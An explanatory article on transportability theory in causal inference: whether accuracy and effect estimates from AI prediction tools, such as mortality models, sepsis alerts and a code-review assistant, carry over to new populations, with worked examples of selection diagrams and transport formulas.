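# Transportability theory and whether AI findings carry over to new settings

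## What it means for a finding to carry over to a new setting

Transportability theory is the branch of causal inference (the study of causes and effects in data) concerned with applying a result outside the population that produced it. Researchers use it to work out which assumptions justify doing so and what data they need from the new population. *External Validity* (2014), by Pearl and Bareinboim, the computer scientists who formalised the theory, describes transportability as a licence to carry causal effects from experiments in one population to another where researchers can only observe. The same reasoning applies to prediction models, which hospitals often adopt from elsewhere.

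Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying during the stay. The brochure gives an AUROC of 0.85, which means there is an 85% chance that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen patient who survived. The figure comes from other hospitals' patients, and the hospital has to decide what it implies for its own patients.

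A model's accuracy in one setting implies rather little on its own about its accuracy in another, as US hospitals found with a sepsis model from the records company Epic. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tested readmission models at new sites, where they generally did worse than models trained on the site's own patients. The exception was a site where readmission was easier to predict, and a model from elsewhere nearly matched the local one. Correcting for the different mix of patients at each site helped very little. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* describes a model that lost accuracy on another hospital's patients. The two groups differed in their mix of operations, surgical approach and blood pressure, and the researchers could not tell how much each difference contributed to the loss. The outcome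 was also hard to interpret, since a stay of more than four days can reflect discharge criteria and bed management as well as recovery.

### Performance claims and effect claims

"This model has an AUROC of 0.85" is a performance claim, while "Using this tool lowers mortality" is an effect claim. Vendors and hospitals easily go from making the first kind of claim to making the second, but the two require different assumptions to carry over to a new setting.

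A model is a fixed rule that turns recorded inputs into a score, so its performance depends on which inputs and outcomes occur together in a population, and how often. A performance claim carries over to a new hospital only if that hospital records the inputs in a comparable way and the outcomes follow from them in much the same way. A hospital with good records can check the claim directly by running the model on past patients and counting the errors.

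A claim about a tool's effect compares what happens to patients when staff use the tool with what happens when they don't, but each patient experiences only one of these. Records from before the tool was introduced include no patients whose doctors used it. The effect also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether nurses act on an alert and whether an intensive care bed is free when they do. A model can have an excellent AUROC without saving any lives if it flags only patients whom doctors are already treating.

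The two claims can even conflict. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* that an effective model may lead to better treatment, which gradually lowers the model's measured performance. If an alert brings help in time, a patient with a high risk score survives and is counted as a false alarm. A fall in accuracy after installation therefore does not by itself show that the tool is failing.

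### Source, target and two senses of transportability

The source population is the group of people or the institution where researchers obtained a finding. The target population is the one where somebody wants to use it. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the original study.

Ploddi and colleagues distinguish generalisability from transportability by how the source relates to the target. In *generalisability*, the source is a non-random part of the target population, whose members all share one data-generating process. In *transportability*, the target lies outside the population the source was drawn from and has its own data-generating process. Their example is a model that predicts cardiovascular disease, built on the records of adults in Manchester hospitals. Using it in all UK hospitals is a question of generalisability, since Manchester's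 hospitals are among them. Using it for patients who visit a family doctor is a question of transportability.

In this example, Ploddi and colleagues explicitly assume that hospital care works the same way across the whole country. If hospitals in Leeds admit different patients or code diagnoses differently, the supposedly easier case becomes more like the harder one. Geography alone can't determine which case applies, because that depends on what one is willing to assume about the processes behind the data.

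Ploddi and colleagues call a model transportable if it keeps its predictive performance in the new setting. In the causal theory, transportability is a property of a quantity, which is transportable if its value in the target can be computed from source results and whatever data the target has, under stated assumptions. A model's accuracy may therefore drop by a third in the target and still be transportable in the causal sense, if someone could have calculated the drop beforehand. A model that keeps its accuracy by luck, when nobody had grounds to expect it, is transportable only in Ploddi and colleagues' sense. The causal sense is more useful for the hospital with the brochure, because the hospital needs the right number for its own patients, whether or not that number is 0.85.

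### Reading the accuracy figures

AUROC measures discrimination, a model's ability to rank cases (patients who have the outcome) above non-cases. It doesn't involve any decision about whom to flag. Once a hospital picks a score above which the alarm sounds, other measures apply, such as how many cases and non-cases the model flags. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* tests models that predict death by transferring them between two American intensive care databases, eICU and MIMIC. A logistic regression trained on eICU was tested on 110 MIMIC patients, and it flagged 18 of the 33 who died and 33 of the 77 who survived.

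| Measure | What it gives | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | Chance that a random case scores above a random non-case | 0.85: the case scores higher in 85 of 100 such pairs |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases that the model flags | 18 of 33 deaths, or 55% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 44 of 77 survivors, or 57% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are cases | 18 of 51 flagged patients, or 35% |
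| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 die |

In the opposite direction, from MIMIC to eICU, the logistic regression flagged 44 of the 117 patients who died and raised 422 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 38% and its positive predictive value was 9%, or about ten false alarms for every death it flagged.

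Bad results in the target show a transfer failure only if the results in the source were better. Another model in the same comparison, a random forest, missed most deaths after transfer, but it also missed most deaths when tested on eICU patients, its source population.

### Diagrams, interventions and independence

A causal diagram represents each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct influence. Each variable also has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from unrecorded background factors. In Pearl and Bareinboim's framework, each equation represents a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it.

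Let X be whether a doctor opens the tool for a patient, Y whether the patient dies, and Z how ill the patient is on arrival. Arrows run from Z to X (doctors open the tool more readily for the very ill), from Z to Y, and from X to Y. P(y | x) is the frequency of death among patients whose doctors opened the tool. P(y | do(x)) is what that frequency would be if every patient's doctor opened it. Computing P(y | do(x)) means deleting the equation for X, setting X to a constant, and leaving the other equations unchanged.

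An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Of 1,000 patients, 400 are severely ill. Doctors open the tool for 300 of these and for 100 of the 600 mild cases. With the tool 24% of severe patients die, and without it 30%; for mild patients the figures are 4% and 5%. So the tool helps both groups. Yet 19% of the patients whose doctors opened it died, against 9% of the others, because the tool went mostly to people who were already in danger. If severity is the only common cause of X and Y, the remedy is to weight the two groups by their share of all patients:

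P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This gives a death rate of 0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 4% = 12% if the tool is used for every patient and 15% if it is used for none. The tool therefore saves 30 lives per thousand patients, but a naive reading of the records would have led the hospital to discard it.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them tells you nothing more about the other. Suppose there is a second hospital where only 100 of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and neither hospital has the tool. At both hospitals, 30% of severe patients and 5% of mild patients die. Overall, 15% of patients die at the first hospital and 7.5% at the second, so knowing a patient's hospital helps predict whether they will die. Once the patient's severity is known, the hospital provides no further information, so death is independent of hospital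 given severity. Arguments that a finding transfers rely on a conditional independence of this kind. Selection diagrams, which mark the mechanisms that may differ between populations, are used to find variables that can play the role severity plays here.

Holding more variables fixed is not always safer, because fixing a common effect of two unrelated variables can make them dependent. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have pneumonia and 100 have a broken hip. The two conditions are unrelated, so 10 people have both. The hospital admits the 190 people with at least one of the conditions and nobody else, which makes admission a common effect of the two. In the town, the rate of pneumonia is 10% with or without a broken hip. Among admitted patients, 10 of the 100 with a broken hip have pneumonia, while all 90 without one do, because pneumonia is the only other reason for admission.

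A model trained on those wards would predict pneumonia for every patient with an intact hip, but an intact hip is no evidence of pneumonia in a family doctor's waiting room. This is one way a model from Manchester's hospitals could go wrong in primary care, even if the diseases behave identically in both places.

Pearl's general rule from 1988 for reading independence off a diagram, d-separation, covers both situations. A path between two variables is blocked, meaning it carries no dependence, if we hold fixed a variable on it that sends out an arrow along the path. It is also blocked if two arrows on the path collide at a variable and we hold fixed neither that variable nor anything downstream of it. If every path between the two variables is blocked, they are independent.

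### From threats to licensing assumptions

Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley popularised the term external validity in their 1963 work on experimental design. They asked which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect can be generalised to, and listed threats to generalising it. For instance, a pre-test may sensitise pupils to the lesson under study, in which case the lesson will do less for pupils who never sat the test. The list gives reasons an effect might not generalise, but no conditions under which a researcher can conclude that it does.

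In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, described a computer program for diagnosing congenital heart disease that they had built at a hospital laboratory in Salt Lake City. The program covered 33 diagnoses and 50 findings. It used Bayes' rule, multiplying the frequency of each disease by the probability of each of the patient's findings in that disease, then rescaling the results to sum to one. In their first 36 cases, its top diagnosis was right at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists. Warner and colleagues wrote that disease frequencies and patients' ages could vary between populations, but that the probability of each symptom within each disease "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next".

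If that is true, moving the program is easy because the new laboratory only has to put in its own disease frequencies. A small worked example from Warner and colleagues shows how much these frequencies matter. It has two diseases, which make up 23% and 77% of patients. For one set of symptoms, the probability of the rarer disease is 1.6%. If the two frequencies are swapped and the symptom probabilities stay the same, the probability of that disease rises to 16%.

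The disease frequencies did shift, even within the same laboratory. In *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Toronto, Veasy and Warner tested the program there in 1963 on 74 new patients. It did about as well as the physicians, giving the correct diagnosis at least a 1% probability in 90% of observations, against their 88%. But the program's table listed the share of patients with a normal heart as 10%, and in the new cases that share was 31.7%. The program's own probabilities averaged 24.1% normal. The patients' symptoms had moved the estimate most of the way towards the true share, but the outdated frequency had kept it too low.

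The test also revealed a problem with the part that was supposed to stay constant. The program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 73% when it used an experienced paediatric cardiologist's observations, but only 50% when it used a third-year resident's. The laboratory was the same, and the patients were largely the same. But the program received symptoms as someone had recorded them, and the probability that a murmur is recorded depends on who examines the patient.

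The evidence on how well the Salt Lake City program worked elsewhere is mixed, though histories of medical computing sometimes describe it as a failure outside its original site. In *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1968), Veasy, Warner and Toronto reported that a physician named Bruce had found their original table workable, although its probabilities differed somewhat from those in a small series of his own patients. They also reported that another user's program, which used a modified table, had outperformed six examining physicians. Both reports come from the program's developers and may be generous. Bruce and a colleague, Yarnall, found that accuracy fell when they used data from three sites. They traced the loss to differences in the conditional probabilities, which Warner and colleagues had expected to stay the same. By 1968 the Salt Lake City team wrote that its figures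 "could be quite different for another laboratory", but this sentence follows a passage on disease frequencies, so the team may have conceded less than it seems.

The field concluded that a program should be used only on the population it was built for. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 58 programs for the US Navy. They cited two psychiatric studies in which statistical programs did worse on new patients than on the patients whose data they were built from, and worse still on patients from another population. Decision trees, whose rules mostly did not come from any single population's records, held up better there. Rogers and colleagues concluded that a program built on one population's statistics must be limited to new cases from that population. This was a problem for them because they wanted a diagnostic aid for medical corpsmen on submarines,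 whose crews are young, healthy and unlike the patients of any hospital.

Thirty-five years later, Pearl and Bareinboim complained that the literature still consisted mainly of threats and rarely offered what they call licensing assumptions, the formal conditions under which a result can carry over. They argued that naming a threat makes a researcher look prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites attack, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They added that stating assumptions requires a language for describing exactly how two populations differ, and that plain English is poorly suited to this. Warner and colleagues had stated their assumption publicly, and although it was partly wrong, it was definite enough for others to check against figures from their own patients and find where it failed. Pearl and Bareinboim supplied a suitable language and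 a procedure for determining, before anyone collects data, whether a set of assumptions is enough to carry a given effect over to a new population.

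## Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A selection diagram is a causal diagram that covers two populations, a source and a target. Pearl and Bareinboim start with an ordinary causal diagram that both populations share. They add a selection node, written S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two. The difference may lie in the variable's equation or in the unrecorded background factors that affect it. They write P for frequencies in the source and P* for those in the target, and they treat moving between the populations as changing the value of S.

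In a selection diagram for the heart program from Salt Lake City, arrows would run from each disease to its symptoms. The program's developers expected only the disease frequencies to vary between laboratories, so their diagram would have an S node pointing at the disease but none at the symptoms. Since the recorded symptoms turned out to depend on who examined the patient, the diagram needed a second S node pointing at the symptoms.

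Leaving an S node out of a selection diagram is a substantive assumption that a mechanism is the same in both populations, and carrying a finding over depends on such assumptions. Adding an S node only allows for a difference, so the conclusions stay valid if the populations turn out to be alike. If every variable has an S node, the source data can't be used, and conclusions about the target must come from its own data.

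Using a shared diagram also means assuming that each variable has the same list of possible direct causes in both populations, though the equations may take any form in either. Pearl and Bareinboim allow some exceptions but leave out cases where the direction of causation reverses between populations.

### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the method with three versions of one problem. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the treatment X would affect the outcome Y in New York, where nobody has run a trial. Ordinary records from New York show that a third variable, Z, is distributed differently there.

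In the first version Z is age, and New Yorkers are older. The diagram has an S node pointing at age and none pointing at the outcome, so people of a given age respond to treatment alike in both cities. The researchers can keep the age-specific results from Los Angeles and replace the age mix:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

This is a transport formula, an expression that combines source and target data to give the quantity wanted in the target. Suppose that under treatment 10% of young people and 30% of old people have a bad outcome. If Los Angeles is 80% young, its overall risk under treatment is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. If New York is 50% young, its risk is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. The same sum for untreated people gives a second risk, and the difference between the two risks is the treatment's effect in New York. (With many characteristics in place of age, researchers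 usually weight individual trial participants instead.)

Demographers have standardised death rates in this way for over a century. Much depends here on Z being age, which is easy to miss because the method looks so natural. In the second version, neither study recorded age, and Z is language proficiency, which rises with age but does not affect treatment or outcome.

An invented example illustrates the problem. Los Angeles is still 80% young. A quarter of its young people and all of its old people are proficient, which makes 400 proficient people in every 1,000, half of them old. In the trial, the risk under treatment is 20% for proficient people and 10% for the rest. In New York, 70% of people are proficient, so reweighting the trial risks by proficiency gives an estimated risk there of 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.17.

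One explanation is that New Yorkers have the same age distribution as Angelenos but learn the language earlier. The S node then points at proficiency, and the Los Angeles figure of 0.14 applies without adjustment. Another explanation is that proficiency depends on age in the same way in both cities, but New York's population is older. In that case, 60% of New Yorkers are old, and the right answer is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. Reweighting by proficiency is wrong under either explanation because proficient New Yorkers and proficient Angelenos are not equally likely to be old.

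More records of the same three variables won't settle which formula to use. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the age diagram can produce any set of frequencies for X, Y and Z that the proxy diagram can, yet the two diagrams require different formulas. They conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, because the choice of formula depends on where a difference comes from, and the data may not show that.

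In the third version the treatment itself changes Z, which in turn affects the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. Suppose a long trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Drug makers then sell products that lower it, and the way people's cholesterol responds to the original drug changes. The "target" here is the same place at a later date, with an S node pointing at cholesterol. The formula becomes:

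P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are now the shares of treated people in the target population at each level of Z. Using P*(z), the shares in the whole target population, would be a mistake because it would include people whose cholesterol the drug did not affect.

### What licenses a formula

The derivation of each of these formulas starts with P(y | do(x), s*), where s* is the target's value of S, and rewrites it until no term contains both a do-operator and S. The source's experiment can then supply the terms with a do-operator but no S, and the target's ordinary records can supply those with S but no do-operator. The rewriting uses ordinary probability and the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, which allow a researcher to drop an irrelevant observation, to swap an intervention for an observation when there is no confounding, and to drop an intervention that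 has no effect. To check whether a rule applies, the researcher deletes certain arrows from the diagram and tests for d-separation.

Deriving the cholesterol formula takes three steps. The first splits the effect by levels of Z, giving Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)). The second replaces P*(y | do(x), z) with the trial's P(y | do(x), z), because heart disease does not depend on the population once treatment and cholesterol are known. The third replaces P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z | x), which is available from the target's records, because nothing unrecorded influences both drug use and cholesterol. If X and Z did have an unrecorded common cause, the third step would fail. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomised experiment in the target could then estimate P*(z | do(x)) directly, and that it would only need to measure Z.

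The middle step depends on S-admissibility. A set of variables is S-admissible if holding it fixed, together with the treatment, makes the outcome independent of the selection nodes. This independence is checked in the diagram with all arrows into X deleted, because randomisation overrides whatever normally determines who receives treatment. Age is S-admissible in the first Los Angeles example. If an S-admissible set consists entirely of pre-treatment characteristics, the age formula applies with that set in place of age. An S node pointing only at X can be ignored, so it doesn't matter if New Yorkers are keener on the treatment than Angelenos.

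Two simple cases are the building blocks for harder ones. An effect is *directly transportable* if it is the same in both populations, as when New Yorkers differ only in learning the language earlier. It is *trivially transportable* if it can be computed from the target's own records. For example, if X affects Y, nothing confounds them and S points at Y, the source's experiment doesn't help, but no experiment is needed because P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x).

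Pearl and Bareinboim combine these cases in a recursive theorem, the third in their paper. It licenses transport of an average effect under any one of these conditions:

- The effect is trivially transportable.
- There is an S-admissible set Z, which the treatment may affect, and the effect of X on Z is itself transportable.
- There is a set W that carries all of the dependence between treatment and outcome, so that X is irrelevant to Y once W is known, and the effect of X on W is transportable.

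Unless the target's records answer the question about Y directly, the theorem replaces it with a question about something closer to X. The diagram is finite and has no loops, so these replacements eventually end. The resulting formula also shows which data investigators need to collect. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams, they need not measure two of the variables anywhere, and they need only two sets of frequencies from the target.

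### A sepsis alert in two hospitals

A hypothetical alert warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. Any benefit comes from getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Let X be whether the alert is on, Z whether antibiotics arrive quickly or slowly, and Y whether the patient dies. Among patients with sepsis, 10% die if they get antibiotics quickly and 20% if they get them slowly, whether or not the alert is on.

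In a randomised trial at the source hospital, the alert raises the share of patients who get fast antibiotics from 0.4 to 0.8. Mortality falls from 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16 to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12, an effect of −0.04. In the target hospital, the pharmacy is slow at night, and the alert raises that share from 0.4 to only 0.5. Mortality there falls from 0.16 to 0.15, an effect of −0.01.

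Before the alert is switched on, the two hospitals look identical. Each treats 40% of patients fast and has 16% mortality. A manager who checked that the patients were similar and the starting mortality was the same would still expect four times the benefit the hospital will get. The S node points at Z because the hospitals differ in how antibiotic timing responds to the alert.

The formula with P*(z | x) handles this, but it requires the target's antibiotic timings with the alert on, which a hospital that hasn't installed the alert doesn't have. The hospital could run a short randomised pilot that records only timings. It might not need the pilot if another variable lies between the alert and the antibiotics.

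Suppose the alert works by sending a nurse to the bedside, and call a prompt bedside review W. In the source trial the alert raises the share of patients with a prompt review from 25% to 75%, and assume that nurses in the target would respond the same way. Nurses in the target already review some patients promptly without any alert, and the hospital's records show that 55% of these patients get fast antibiotics, against 35% of the others. With the alert on, the fast share would be 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.50. This is a use of the recursive theorem, and Pearl and Bareinboim derive the general formula for such a chain:

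P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

The target can now predict the disappointing −0.01 before spending anything on installation. The trial doesn't have to record reviews and timings for the same patients. But the calculation fails if an unrecorded factor makes certain patients likely to get both a prompt review and fast antibiotics, and severity of illness could easily do that.

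Even without the nurses, antibiotic timing is no longer S-admissible if unmeasured severity affects both how fast a patient gets antibiotics and whether the patient dies. Timing is then a common effect of S and severity, like hospital admission in the example of pneumonia and broken hips. Holding it fixed makes S and severity dependent and opens the path S → Z ← severity → Y, so the trial's mortality figures can't be reused in the target.

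Suppose half the patients at each hospital are severely ill. Fast antibiotics halve everyone's risk of death, from 30% to 15% for severe patients and from 10% to 5% for mild ones. In the source, patients get antibiotics in order of arrival, so speed doesn't depend on severity. Mortality in its trial is again 10% with fast antibiotics and 20% with slow. In the target, doctors treat severe patients first. Turning on the alert still raises the share of patients who get fast antibiotics from 0.4 to 0.5, but the additional patients treated fast could differ in severity from those in the source.

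| Target, per 1,000 patients | Severe, fast | Severe, slow | Mild, fast | Mild, slow | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert off | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 140 |
| Alert on, severe patients gain | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 125 |
| Alert on, mild patients gain | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 135 |

The alert saves 15 lives per thousand in one case and 5 in the other, while the transport formula predicts 10 in both. None of the source trial, the target's records from before the alert, or overall antibiotic timings can show which case holds. When severe patients gain, patients given fast antibiotics die more often than those given slow ones (15% against 10%), although fast antibiotics halve every patient's risk. If both hospitals record severity, then severity and timing together are S-admissible, and the target can work out the right row of the table from its own counts.

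### Completeness, and findings from several sources

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledged that their recursive theorem fails to find a formula for some transportable effects. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, introduced a procedure called sID that finds the formulas the theorem misses. It breaks the effect into factors, one for each cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes, and looks for each factor in the source's experiment or the target's records. If it finds them all, it returns the transport formula. Otherwise, it returns the part of the diagram responsible for the failure, a structure called an s-hedge.

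They proved that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it returns a formula whenever one exists. If it fails to return one, then two models can fit the diagram and give the same results for every experiment in the source and every record in the target, but still give different effects in the target.

The smallest such diagram has an arrow from X to Y, a hidden common cause of both, and an S node pointing at Y. Bareinboim and Pearl's proof uses a deliberately extreme pair of models, which can be illustrated with two hospitals, the source and the target. At both, half of all patients are frail, and doctors give a drug to exactly that half, but nobody records who is frail. In the source, frail patients die without the drug and robust patients die with it. Nobody dies under ordinary care, but half the patients would die if everyone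 took the drug. In the target, everyone dies under ordinary care. The drug may work in reverse there, killing the frail and saving the robust, so that giving it to everyone would save half, or everyone there may die regardless. We can't tell which is true from any experiment in the source, or from the target's records, because robust patients there never receive the drug.

An effect can also fail to transport when no S node points at the outcome, because the same obstacle can arise at an earlier variable on a path to the outcome. It is therefore not enough to check only whether the outcome is produced the same way in the new setting.

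sID is complete only relative to what is in the diagram. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the equations and allows any variable to alter the effect of any other, which Pearl and Bareinboim describe as a worst-case analysis. A researcher willing to assume, say, that two causes don't interact may obtain a formula where sID finds none. Without such an assumption, the researcher may still be able to calculate bounds on the effect. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that the diagram is right or that there are enough patients to estimate the terms.

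Adding more source populations can also help. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, complained that standard meta-analysis takes weighted averages of studies from different populations, "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposed breaking the effect of interest into parts and taking each part from a study whose population shares the relevant mechanism with the target. In his example of eight studies, some can't provide the effect because their populations differ too much from the target. They still contain usable parts, such as the frequency of the outcome given treatment and a covariate, which make the estimates from other studies more precise.

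Pearl and Bareinboim report from their later work that combining several sources can sometimes give the effect in a new setting when no single source can. For example, a third hospital might want the sepsis alert but have no useful records of its own. At hospital A, staff respond to the alert as they would at the third hospital, with the fast share rising from 0.4 to 0.5, but A's patients have resistant infections and die at different rates. At hospital B, patients die at the same rates as at the third hospital, 10% after a fast response and 20% after a slow one, but staff respond much faster. Neither trial is enough alone, but taking timings from A and mortality from B yields an effect of −0.01. Averaging the two trials' effects would have no clear meaning for the third hospital. Researchers are still developing this part of the theory. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) restates the definitions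 for several sources with different experiments to examine how its own, more general formalism handles them.

### Who knows enough to draw the diagram?

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright object that all this requires knowledge researchers seldom have. Randomised trials are attractive because they work without a full account of what causes the outcome. Deaton and Cartwright argue that trials lose this advantage when a result is carried elsewhere, because doing so requires a complete and correct causal structure. Pearl (2018) quotes and disputes their argument in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*.

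Pearl replied that transport requires a different and more manageable kind of knowledge. Researchers may know nothing about why some patients take a treatment and others don't, which is the problem a trial deals with. But they may know a good deal about the differences between populations that matter for transport. For example, they partly control who enters a trial. He added that completeness rules out the complaint that the assumptions are too strong, because if the analysis shows an assumption to be necessary, no rival method can avoid it without making another.

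Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, recommended Pearl and Bareinboim's work but objected that knowing some of the differences between two populations is not enough, because one must also know that everything else relevant is similar. They cited Pearl and Bareinboim's statement that a missing selection node represents an assumption of sameness. The theorems show which facts must hold for a prediction to be correct. Deaton and Cartwright think that justifying belief in those facts usually takes a web of theory, observation and experiment that no formal system can replace.

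Deaton and Cartwright have the stronger argument about how much knowledge transport requires. Transport is justified by the nodes missing from the diagram, which mark where two hospitals are assumed not to differ, and knowing how the hospitals differ is a poor guide to where they are alike. Pearl's later position is also less confident. Pearl (2019), writing with Bareinboim, describes the assumptions behind external validity as "more involved" than those behind internal validity, since they concern how people entered the study, what makes the populations different, and how those differences change the effect. The two warn that a researcher who can judge one kind of assumption may not be able to judge the other.

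Pearl is right, though, that refusing to draw the diagram doesn't remove the assumptions. A hospital that expects the trial's effect of −0.04 is assuming that its antibiotic treatment will speed up as much as the source's did, even if no one there has thought about it. Drawing the diagram makes this assumption visible, so that a pharmacist can challenge it.

Some situations don't fit the framework well. Deaton and Cartwright mention causes that act on each other simultaneously, like price and demand, which a diagram without loops can't represent directly. A similar loop occurs in a hospital if frequent alarms make nurses respond more slowly, and slower responses lead to sicker patients and more alarms.

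### The extrapolator's circle

Cartwright argues more broadly that a trial shows that a treatment worked somewhere, and that the claim "it will work here" needs its own evidence. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one consequence of this the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they can't study the target fully, but to justify extrapolating they have to show that the target resembles the source in the ways that matter causally. If they know enough to show that, they may already know the answer without the source study.

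Steel thinks that partial knowledge can be enough. In book passages reproduced in Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel proposes comparing source and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ, and preferably at late stages, where any earlier difference that matters would show up. His example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Testing it on people would be unethical, so toxicologists instead compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise it. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice detoxify aflatoxin very effectively, while rats and humans don't. The rat is therefore the better guide to humans.

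Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this solution is usually unavailable when the aim is to predict what a new policy will do. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, so there were traces in the target to examine, but a policy that nobody has tried leaves no traces. Khosrowi's example is a programme that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria, which works only if people hang the nets over their beds. In some places they may use them for fishing instead. In a region without nets, statistics on what people already do can't show how they would use them. Handing some out would settle the question, but that means running the experiment in the target.

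Khosrowi also argues that reweighting deals with only the shallowest differences between populations. Suppose that smaller classes help pupils more when teachers are good. A researcher can adjust for a region with weaker teachers, provided that teacher quality plays the same role there, but a factor's role may differ between regions. Extra tuition, for example, might add to the benefit of schooling in one region and reduce it in another, where other pupils stigmatise those who need it. A selection diagram represents such a difference with an S node pointing at the pupils' results, and reweighting by the amount of tuition is then no longer justified. The theory can represent the problem, but it gives a researcher no way to determine whether the node belongs there.

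Circularity is less of a problem for the sepsis alert than for the bed nets, because antibiotics already arrive at varying speeds in a hospital with no alert. If timing is S-admissible, the target hospital's mortality at each speed must match the source's mortality for patients without the alert. The target hospital can check this in its existing records. In the example with hidden severity, those records would show mortality of 15% with fast antibiotics and 13% with slow, against 10% and 20% in the source, so the hospital would know not to use the formula. A match would be weaker evidence, since the alert could still change which patients get antibiotics fast.

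The target also needs far less new data than it would to measure the whole effect. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial needs about 20,500 patients per arm to detect a fall in mortality from 16% to 15%, but only about 385 per arm to detect a rise in fast antibiotics from 40% to 50%. A pilot that small would provide almost no information about the effect on deaths by itself, but its results can be combined with the source's mortality figures to predict that effect.

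A pilot's results also have to be extrapolated, from a few wards to the whole hospital. Deaton and Cartwright stress that causal relations can change when a programme grows. A pharmacy that copes with alerts from two wards, for example, may not cope with alerts from twenty. Khosrowi suggests supplementing numbers with qualitative evidence, such as interviews and expert judgement, because people can sometimes report what they would do under a policy that doesn't exist yet. He warns that they may overrate their own compliance or have reasons to misreport it, and that their answers rarely give the size of an effect. The night pharmacist probably knows why antibiotics are late, and that knowledge determines where the S node goes, even if it doesn't supply the 0.5.

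## Estimating what an AI tool would do in a new population

A software company is considering an AI tool that helps programmers find defects in each other's code. In a hypothetical randomised trial at other firms, researchers scored 100 code reviewers on how well they found defects. The tool raised junior reviewers' scores by 10 points and lowered senior reviewers' scores by 2, perhaps because the seniors spent time checking suggestions they didn't need. Since 70% of the participants were junior, the average gain was 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 points.

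Only 20% of the company's own reviewers are junior. If its juniors and seniors respond like those in the trial, the company should expect an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points. Seniority is an *effect modifier*, meaning that the size of the effect varies with it.

This is the transport formula from the Los Angeles example, applied once with the tool and once without it. But trials usually record many characteristics, and most combinations of them match at most one participant, so researchers need a statistical model instead of a table of groups.

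### Conditions for carrying the effect over

*Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for epidemiologists, sets out the requirements for using a trial to estimate a treatment's effect in a new population. The trial has to be internally valid, which randomisation mostly ensures. The trial and target populations also have to satisfy exchangeability and positivity, and the treatment has to be the same in both.

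*Exchangeability given covariates* is S-admissibility stated for averages. It means that people with the same recorded characteristics would have the same average outcome in both places, with or without the tool. If the company only wants to know the difference the tool makes, a weaker condition is enough. People with the same recorded characteristics must have the same average gain in both places, even if their average scores differ. Researchers then need to adjust only for characteristics that modify the gain and are more common in one place than the other. A selection diagram can't identify these characteristics, because its arrows don't show whether a cause of the outcome also changes the size of the gain.

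The estimate also depends on whether "the same gain" means the same difference or the same ratio. Suppose juniors in the trial miss 20% of defects without the tool and 10% with it, while the company's juniors miss 40% without it. If the tool halves misses everywhere, the company's juniors will miss 20% with it. If it removes 10 percentage points everywhere, they will miss 30%. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) proves that both assumptions can hold at once only if the treatment has no average effect or if people of a given type have the same average outcomes in both places. Epidemiologists often trust ratios to carry over, but Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason why they should in general, and recommend deciding case by case.

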